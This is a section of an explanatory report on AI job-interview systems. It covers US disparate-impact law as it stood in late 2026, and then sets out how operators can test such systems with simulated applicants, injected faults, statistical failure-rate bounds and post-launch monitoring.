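An employer might show that its interview is valid and still lose at the third step, where the applicant proposes a better alternative. For failed interviews, an obvious alternative is to interview those people again. At the Philippine firm's estimated $2.48 per human interview, repeating all 240 failed interviews in the worked example would cost about $595. Both interviews and lawsuits cost more in the United States.

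The applicant's lawyers would also do better to challenge the practice of counting system failures as rejections than to challenge the interview as a whole. The interview may well predict performance, but a crashed call gives the employer no information about how someone would do the job. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, former EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows (2026) asks of any screening device, "does it actually measure what the job requires?" But to make this argument, applicants need logs that distinguish a system failure from a withdrawal, and only the employer and its vendor have them.

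### Who enforces the test in late 2026

The Uniform Guidelines apparently remained in effect in early December 2026, but the EEOC plans to repeal them. Its agenda scheduled the final rule for November 2026 and the repeal to take effect in January 2027, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, but the agency does not seem to have issued the rule yet. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines had gone to the White House for review. A separate proposal would end the duty to keep records for analysing selection by race, sex and ethnicity.

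Repeal would change less than employers may hope. Ogletree Deakins notes that both the applicant's claim and the employer's defence are in the statute, which only Congress can change. Employers would lose an officially approved way to prove that a test is valid, and courts might still apply the old principles. The firm advises employers to keep their records.

Federal agencies have already stopped most of their own enforcement. The EEOC decided to end investigations based on disparate impact, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* explains that the Office of Personnel Management removed the Uniform Guidelines from its hiring rules in July, but federal agencies must still use job-related procedures.

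NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026) reports that the EEOC also voted 2–1 on 8 December to stop collecting large employers' annual figures on the race and sex of their staff. Investigators used those figures to decide which employers to examine, although the figures covered only employees and so never showed who had failed an AI interview. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, says the agency can still demand data during an investigation.

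The Office of Legal Counsel's June opinion bases the legal case for the retreat on the argument that almost every hiring process has a disparate impact on some group, so employers who fear lawsuits will hire by race to balance their numbers. One of its examples is New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that this was itself discrimination. To prevent pressure to hire by race, the opinion would treat hiring tests as job-related unless they are irrational or arbitrary, and require strong proof of both the cause of a gap and a workable alternative.

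This worry is reasonable when a valid test produces unequal results, but it hardly applies to offering a retake to everyone whose interview failed. The employer doesn't need to know anyone's race to offer one. Rejecting people because the software crashed also looks arbitrary by the opinion's own standard. An employer might reply that it was reasonable to move on with the candidates it had, but that would be more convincing for one urgent vacancy than for a hiring campaign that runs for months.

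Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the opinion may persuade judges but does not have the force of law. Private plaintiffs can still sue under Title VII. The opinion also doesn't address age discrimination, which is at issue in the best-known case about hiring software. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening tools disadvantaged applicants over 40, which the company denies. In May 2025, a federal court in California allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have ruled that outside applicants can't bring disparate-impact claims about age, so whether an applicant can bring one may depend on where they apply.

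States have moved in the opposite direction from the federal government. Illinois bans employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, even if they did not intend it. California's rules on automated hiring cover disparate impact and make an employer's anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a claim. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025. An employer that recruits nationally therefore has good reason to keep calculating impact ratios.

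Patients and benefits claimants have much less protection of this kind. Title VII covers only employment. Title VI of the same act bans racial discrimination by bodies that receive federal money, such as many hospitals and state benefits offices, but since 2001 individuals have been unable to sue under it over unintentional effects. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own Title VI rules. A benefits office whose phone system fails twice as often for one ethnic group as for others may never have to defend that in court, so the difference will probably go unnoticed unless the office compares the failure rates itself.

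## Testing an AI interviewer before and during use

An operator can compare failure rates between groups only after some interviews have failed. It can find many faults earlier by testing the AI interviewer on simulated applicants, language models that play the person being interviewed. Simulated applicants can take hundreds of interviews in a day, and nobody loses a job when one goes wrong. But the results are useful only if simulated applicants behave enough like real ones.

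### How well simulated applicants predict real ones

The best evidence comes from InterviewPlayground, a simulator that Ivey and colleagues released in October 2026. Each simulated person has a short description, such as a 42-year-old Asian American, and a low, medium or high level of six behavioural traits:

- knowledge of the topic
- understanding of the questions
- ability to reflect on their own experience
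- memory
- length of answers
- willingness to disclose sensitive information

A language model writes 200 memories for each simulated person, 194 about their life in general and six about the interview topic. When the interviewer asks a question, the simulator picks the five memories that seem most relevant, with some random error to imitate forgetting. The model then answers in character.

Ivey and colleagues checked the simulator by running 15 studies twice, once with simulated participants and once with real ones. Five AI interviewers, all built on GPT-5.4 mini, each covered three topics: weight management, Asian American identity and politics, and the use of generative AI at work. Each study with real participants had 30 people, 450 in total, and interviews lasted up to 30 minutes. Across 12 measures, the average correlation between the simulated and human results was 0.86. The table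 shows six of the 12.

| Measure | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Number of leading questions | 0.98 | 0.93–0.99 |
| Share of planned topics covered | 0.95 | 0.85–0.98 |
| Number of unclear questions | 0.85 | 0.60–0.95 |
| Amount of relevant material in the answers | 0.74 | 0.37–0.91 |
| Participants' overall experience | 0.67 | 0.25–0.88 |
| Participants' comfort | 0.60 | 0.13–0.85 |

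Some intervals are wide because each correlation comes from only 15 pairs of studies. Even so, a developer can learn a lot from simulation about which of two interviewers covers more topics, and much less about which one people will find more comfortable. Simulated scores can also correlate highly with real ones and still be consistently too high or too low. The simulator underestimated both comfort and overall experience, so an operator shouldn't treat a simulated failure rate as a forecast of the real one.

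The researchers also read the transcripts with the worst experience ratings, eight from real participants and eight from simulated ones for each interviewer. Repetitive questioning was the most common failure in both sets. Some interviewers kept asking nearly the same question when they didn't get a sufficient answer, and one real participant complained of being asked for the sixth time. Simulation would have revealed this fault before any real person encountered it. A job candidate with no example to give could get stuck in the same way.

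### What simulated applicants leave out

InterviewPlayground simulates research interviews. Its human participants earned $15 an hour and had nothing to lose by complaining, whereas a job candidate may exaggerate, hide irritation or agree with a wrong summary to seem pleasant. Ivey and colleagues also left out hostile participants and those with mental or physical impairments because these traits are complex, high-stakes and relatively rare, but an operator with 10,000 applicants will encounter both groups.

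Simulated people also voice discomfort more directly than real ones. They tended to say something like "I don't really want to get into it", which prompted the interviewer to move on. Real participants more often kept quiet and reported the question or left a note in the survey afterwards. Testing with simulated people can therefore make an interviewer look more considerate than it is.

The simulated participants answer in text, so their interviews contain no accents, background noise or speech recognition errors. *EVA-Bench* fills part of this gap with simulated callers who speak. It tested 12 voice systems on customer and staff service calls, some with a French accent, café noise or both. When calls had both, the task completion rate fell by an average of 19 percentage points for systems that use separate speech recognition, while systems that process audio directly stayed within five points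 of their usual rate. Systems with separate speech recognition also often failed to respond to short utterances, so a test needs many short answers such as "yes" and "no".

Simulated callers make mistakes too. *EVA-Bench* had to rerun 12% of its calls because of caller errors, nearly always a failure to follow instructions. An operator that doesn't check for these errors may blame the interviewer for a fault in the test.

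Some tests need real people. An operator can pay people who stammer, deaf people, older people and second-language speakers to take practice interviews, then ask them privately what went wrong. Participants should know that it is a test and that no job depends on it.

### Injecting faults

Ordinary test interviews may never include a dropped call or an absent recruiter, so testers can use fault injection, which means causing such faults on purpose to see how the system responds. Many benchmarks avoid these cases. *DuplexWorld* (2026), a test of voice agents, reruns a call if the infrastructure fails and never scores the failed one. This is fair when comparing models, but it excludes the calls an interview operator needs to study.

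For the customer service job, a basic set of tests could look like this:

| Injected fault | Correct response | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Cut ten seconds of audio from an answer | Say that part of the answer is missing and ask for it again | Time until the applicant hears this, and whether the record marks the gap |
| Delay a reply by 15 seconds | Play a recorded message within about five seconds, then continue or offer a call | Length of the silence, and whether the system treats the applicant as absent |
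| Delete "not" from "I have not worked nights" | Read the fact back before saving it, and correct it | Whether the saved fact is right |
| Force the same question three times | Stop before the third time, apologise and move on | Number of repeats, and which answer the system keeps |
| Make every recruiter unavailable | Say how long the wait is, offer a booked call and keep the applicant's place | Whether the call takes place, and what the file says until then |

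The 15-second delay and the three repeats follow *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), which injects similar faults into AI agents. Every test should also produce four separate results:

- **Time to detection** runs from the start of the fault until the system logs it, in seconds and in turns.
- **Honest notice** means that the applicant hears what went wrong before the interview moves on, without a made-up cause.
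- **Successful handoff** means that a person speaks to the applicant at the promised time and has the right notes.
- **An intact record** keeps every confirmed answer, marks every lost one and blocks the score until someone has dealt with the fault.

A single pass mark would hide differences in how models handle faults. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, models that reason at length before they act noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than simpler models from the same families, but changed their plan 10.4 points more often. The two kinds of model recovered about equally often, so a developer who measured only recovery would have missed their different weaknesses.

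The tester has to measure how long the applicant waits to hear a reply. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-Live began to answer after 0.8 seconds by its own timestamps. Sending the audio through OpenAI's service added almost 1.4 seconds, so the listener waited more than two seconds.

Every fault test also needs a matching interview without the fault. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so a bad result after an injected fault may just be ordinary variation. The tester must also confirm that the fault occurred. Two of the paper's four faults took effect in only 71% and 74% of the planned trials, because the agent never used the tool they affected. Similarly, deleting the "not" from an answer about night shifts tests nothing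 if the interviewer never asks about them. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes a program that handles this well by sitting between an agent and its tools, injecting faults on a repeatable schedule and logging each one.

### Testing silent failures

A test can easily contain too many obvious faults. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), 90% of the injected faults are timeouts, error messages, rate limits or network failures. None of these is a plausible but wrong answer, such as a transcript that is missing the word "not". An AI interviewer could do very well on that mix and still save false information.

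Testers should also interpret the result of a corrupted transcript in light of what the system could have known. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two tests can have the same fault and the same outcome even though only one gave the agent evidence of the error. In one version of the night-shift test, the candidate could later mention that she has had her evenings free since March. An interviewer that ignores this has missed a clue. In another version, she says nothing more about it, and the interviewer can only discover the error by reading the fact back to her. The tester should run both versions and have some simulated candidates accept a wrong read-back, as a nervous person might.

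Better instructions may not fix a failure that these tests reveal. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* found that telling agents to check each result did not help them detect more faults. Software that requires a read-back before saving an important fact is more promising.

An operator that rents its AI interviewer usually can't create faults inside the vendor's system, such as a deleted word, but it can mute a microphone, play noise down the line and make its own recruiters unavailable. For tests that need access to the system, it can ask the vendor for a test mode and the logs, preferably before signing the contract.

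### How many clean interviews are enough

If an AI interviewer gets through 100 test interviews without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 3%. When the true rate is p, the chance that n independent interviews all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

| Clean interviews | Upper 95% bound on the failure rate |
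|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A pilot of 20 interviews without a failure is weak evidence that an AI interviewer is reliable. Software that fails in 7% of interviews, the rate in the Philippine transcripts, would get through 20 without a failure 23% of the time. The 100 AMIE chats had no safety stops, but that is still consistent with a true stop rate of about 3%.

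An operator needs about 300 interviews without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1%. If one of the 300 fails, the upper bound on the rate rises to about 1.6%, and the operator would need around 475 interviews in total, with no further failures, to get it below 1%. An operator that fixes the fault has to start counting again, because the earlier interviews tested different software.

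The formula assumes that the interviews are independent and resemble the real ones, so ten interviews with each of 30 simulated applicants are not equivalent to interviews with 300 different people. Repeats are still useful because voice systems are inconsistent, and one successful run of a difficult case is weak evidence that a system can handle it reliably. *EVA-Bench* ran each scenario five times and compared the share of scenarios that a system passed at least once with the system's estimated chance of passing all five runs. The median gap on accuracy was 44 percentage points.

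The bound also applies only to the kinds of applicants in the test. If the software completes 300 interviews with American speakers without a failure, it still needs to be tested in another 300 with Vietnamese speakers before the same bound can apply to them.

An interview should count as clean only if someone has checked it for silent failures and found none. If the check catches only half of them, the upper bound on the failure rate after 300 apparently clean interviews is about 2%. Listening to 300 ten-minute recordings in full takes 50 hours, but checking only the facts that could decide the outcome would be much quicker.

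### Turning an incident into a permanent test

A fault that has already happened makes a good test case, because nobody can dismiss it as far-fetched. Take the interview in which "Alex" kept repeating "vertical bar Pilates". The cause is unknown, but the company could build a test from the likeliest explanation:

1. Put "Pilates|" in the job details and have a simulated candidate apply.
2. Write down the correct response before running the test. The interviewer should ask about availability without reading out the symbol, and keep the answer.
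3. Run the test on the version that failed. If the loop doesn't appear, the test has probably missed the cause.
4. Fix the fault and run the test again, with other symbols in other places, so that a fix for one character isn't enough to pass.
5. Repeat the test before every release.

A second test should force the repetition directly, because the system should stop a loop whatever caused it. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes a tool that could help with both tests. It records what an agent and its tools did in a run, then applies a chosen fault so the developer can compare the results.

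Each test needs more than one run. If the loop appears in 5% of runs, a single run will miss it 95% of the time. By the same 3 / n rule, it takes about 60 clean runs to show that the loop now appears in less than 5% of runs.

Most incidents that are useful for testing will never get wide public attention. A company can build tests from applicants' complaints, interrupted handoffs and errors that listeners find in recordings. An actor can re-record the applicant's words so that the company doesn't have to keep a real person's interview for years. The new recording should match the original accent and noise as closely as possible, or the test may no longer reproduce the error.

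### What incident databases and reporting rules miss

Public databases of AI incidents can suggest faults to test for. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD's monitor. The database relies on volunteers' submissions, the monitor uses language models to sort news stories, and both depend heavily on the press. According to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), seven submitters had supplied more than 70% of the incidents in the database.

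Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass to enter an AI incident database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, record it and report it. The people who run the database must then find the report and judge that it fits. If half of the incidents that reached each filter passed it, only one in 64 would get in. Kendiana Colin's interview had a good chance of getting in because she filmed it and the press covered it. A missing "not" would normally fail at the first filter, detection, because the candidate never learns of it.

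The counts are therefore weak evidence of how often AI interviews fail. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns that such data usually reflect reporting behaviour more than how often incidents happen, and *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that they overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. A rise in reports could mean more failures, more interviews or more journalists interested in them. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) notes that an incident can also take months to appear in the databases, by which time most hiring campaigns are over.

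Vendors can't rely on legal reporting rules to learn about each other's failures. The EU's future incident reports will rarely cover one person's lost interview, and the authorities have no duty to publish them. California's rules, and New York's from 2027, apply only to a handful of developers of the most advanced models and cover only extreme events, such as catastrophic harm and loss of control. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026.

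*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers and operators can collect full data on their own systems, whereas public databases hold only what somebody has reported or submitted. To learn about faults that never reach those databases, an operator can require its vendor by contract to report every serious fault that any of the vendor's customers finds. Vendors may resist, but employers that use the same software shouldn't each have to discover the same fault.

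### Monitoring after launch

Once real interviews begin, an operator can calculate a failure rate, which no public database can provide, because it knows how many interviews took place. Mengesha and colleagues recommend asking a question that specifies the people, their exposure, the harm and the period. The operator of an AI interviewer could ask, "Among applicants who started an interview, how many lost an answer to a system fault this month?"

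There is little standard guidance on testing an AI interviewer before and during use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects the views of federal staff and about 200 outside experts for NIST, the American standards agency. The experts wanted clearer baselines and limits that trigger a review. Another problem was that logs were scattered across suppliers. An operator can reduce this problem by giving each interview one reference number that appears in every supplier's log. One participant warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy, so a survey can point to possible faults but can't show how often they occur.

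A baseline makes it possible to set such a limit. If 2% of interviews normally fail and the operator runs 1,000 a week, it should expect 20 failures. Chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 4.4:

√(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 4.4

A limit three standard deviations above the average would trigger a review at 34 failures, but it would miss a fault that affects few people. If 50 of the 1,000 applicants use one phone network, and its failure rate jumps from 2% to 10%, the expected weekly total rises only from 20 to 24. On that network alone, expected failures rise from one to five, and five or more would happen by chance in less than 1% of normal weeks. The operator should therefore also count failures by phone network, device, language and software version. As with combinations of groups, an unusual count is a reason to listen to recordings before changing anything.

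A sudden drop in recorded failures can also be a bad sign, because the detector may have stopped working. The operator can check this with a daily test call that contains a known fault. In another test call, the operator can ask for a recruiter and see whether one answers. These calls should use the same phone lines and software as real interviews, but the operator should never introduce a fault into a real applicant's interview.

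### Retesting after a change

The operator should retest after any change to the language model, speech recognition, synthetic voice, instructions, question guide or phone supplier. Each retest should repeat the ordinary interviews, the fault tests and all the cases from past incidents. At $1.30 per interview, the lowest estimate from the Philippines, 300 test interviews would cost $390, not counting the time to check them.

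Recordings of past interviews are enough to test new speech recognition or scoring. A new interviewing model may ask questions that the recorded answers don't fit, so to test it fully, the operator needs simulated applicants that can respond.

Testing the old and new versions on the same simulated applicants makes it easier to tell whether the new one is worse. Suppose the old version fails with eight of 300 applicants and the new one with 17. A standard comparison of the two rates gives about a 7% probability of a gap at least this large by chance. But if five applicants had a failure with both versions, three only with the old and 12 only with the new, the operator can compare just the 15 whose result changed. A split at least as uneven as 12 to three would happen by chance only about 3.5% of the time, which is better evidence that the new version is worse. The operator can also read the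 12 transcripts to look for the cause.

If the new version passes, an employer should still try to wait until one hiring campaign has ended and the next has not begun before switching, so that candidates for the same job are interviewed by the same software. It should keep the old version available for as long as the supplier allows, in case real interviews reveal a fault that the tests missed.

An operator can run a small fixed set of tests every morning before the first interview. These tests can reveal a large change that a supplier has made to the model without renaming it. If the results are much worse than usual, the operator can postpone that day's interviews or have recruiters conduct them while it runs the full set of tests.
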